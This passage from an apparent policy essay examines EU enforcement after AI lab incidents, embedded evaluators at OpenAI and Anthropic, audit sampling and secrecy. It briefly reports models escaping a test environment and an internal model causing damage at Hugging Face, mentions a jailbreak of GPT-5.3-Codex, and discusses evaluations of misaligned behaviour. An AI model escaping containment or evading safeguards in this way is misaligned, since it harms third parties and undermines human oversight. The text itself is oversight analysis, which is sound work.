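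The summer's incidents led the Commission to ask more pointed questions. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By late November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices.

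A trace would help most with the question about changed risk assessments. A good answer from OpenAI would name the entry that was wrong, such as the assumption that its test environment would contain the models, and show which tests, safeguards and decisions changed as a result. If OpenAI only listed new safeguards, the Commission would have to work out the connections itself.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had made no finding and imposed no fine over the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although lawyers dispute whether the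 Act covers such research. If proceedings opened in December and took as long as the Temu case, a fine would come in mid-2028.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A regulator can't tell from documents whether a company works as it describes. In autumn 2026, both companies let outside evaluators into their offices, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. This is an improvement on the terms of METR's October review, when Anthropic still held a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees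 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR again, Transluce, and the research organisations Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research published its own conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

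| Evaluator | Team and duration | What it may see | What the company may redact or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like access, with company equipment and internal tools | Certain sensitive findings, but it has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | At first, selected models (including unreleased ones), training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
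| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

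Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. But Transluce takes no payment from the company, will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined, and plans to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

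Two of OpenAI's restrictions would leave gaps in a trace. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Much of the evidence about why somebody approved a risky step is unwritten, so this rule mainly affects the last two links, the decision and the responsible person. Transluce can't publish results on internal models, and a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The AI Office could probably request them too, though OpenAI might argue that the Act doesn't cover models under research.

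If the Commission used its powers fully, the AI Office's own testers could see more than any of OpenAI's assessors, but the Commission may struggle to find testers. When it appoints an independent expert, it must take into account any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. That rule is sensible, but it counts against some of the people who know these companies best. The Future of Life Institute, citing the shortage of qualified evaluators, proposed disregarding past ties until August 2028 and applying strict rules after that. The final regulation has no such transition period.

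The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A workshop in January 2027 will cover embedded evaluators, who get employee-like access over a longer period. The questions in the Commission's *Call for participants* include when a provider may redact a report and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made their own decisions, at least for now, on several points where the AI Office is still asking for advice.

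### Box-ticking and limited staff

Providers could learn to fill in these tables without thinking about them, much as the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork. A language model could produce forty plausible traces in a few minutes. The AI Office could avoid this by building every trace itself from the provider's records, but that would take far longer than asking the provider to.

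Staff time is already a concern. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, several civil society groups warn EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like evaluation results. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

Sampling is a reasonable compromise. The provider fills in all the traces, and officials rebuild a few from the original records without telling the provider in advance which ones. Suppose there are 40 traces and four contain a broken link. An official who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four, and checking 20 raises that to 95%. Officials should check every trace for the gravest risks. Complaints and whistleblowers can also point them to a particular trace.

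Independent retesting makes it even harder for a provider to pass on good paperwork alone, and it need not be expensive. In the election scenario, 200 attempted conversations would easily distinguish safeguards that stop 88% of attempts from those that stop 40%, because the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. To tell 88% from the required 85%, testers would need about 1,000 attempts, and more if they all used similar tricks. The AI Office could start with the small test and pay for the large one only if the result was close. The UK AI Security Institute quickly jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex, which shows how much a short outside test can reveal.

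### Definitions that providers choose

A trace can be consistent even when the provider's standard is bad. If the invented provider had set its limit at 45,000 lost votes instead of 450, the trace would be just as consistent, and the model would pass easily.

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions it has little control over. Providers decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and they often present these choices as technical. For example, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in capability tests. She considers this defensible, but the system card doesn't identify it as a choice about which error to prefer. She wants the AI Office to publish a taxonomy of the points at which providers make such judgements. Each provider would have to disclose what it chose at each point, but would remain free to make its own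 choice.

This criticism is fair, because tracing is much better at finding contradictions than at finding low standards. Officials could adopt part of her idea straight away by marking which entries in each trace the provider chose rather than measured. In the election scenario, these would include the 450-vote limit, the tier boundaries and the use of the upper end of the trial's range. Comparing these choices across providers would show which company had picked an unusually generous limit. The thresholds that the AI Office is commissioning could also give it its own position to argue from.

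### Secrecy

The public sees almost none of this. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation requires neither, though it has detailed rules for protecting business secrets.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, but outsiders can still learn whether redactions matter. For its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria. When Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the November assessment, METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

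The AI Office could similarly publish how many traces it had checked, how many had gaps and which kinds of link had failed, without revealing their contents. Disclosing that the provider's safeguard test in the election scenario had left out evasion would help an attacker very little, because anyone planning to manipulate an election would try evasion anyway. The provider would probably still object to voters learning about the omission.
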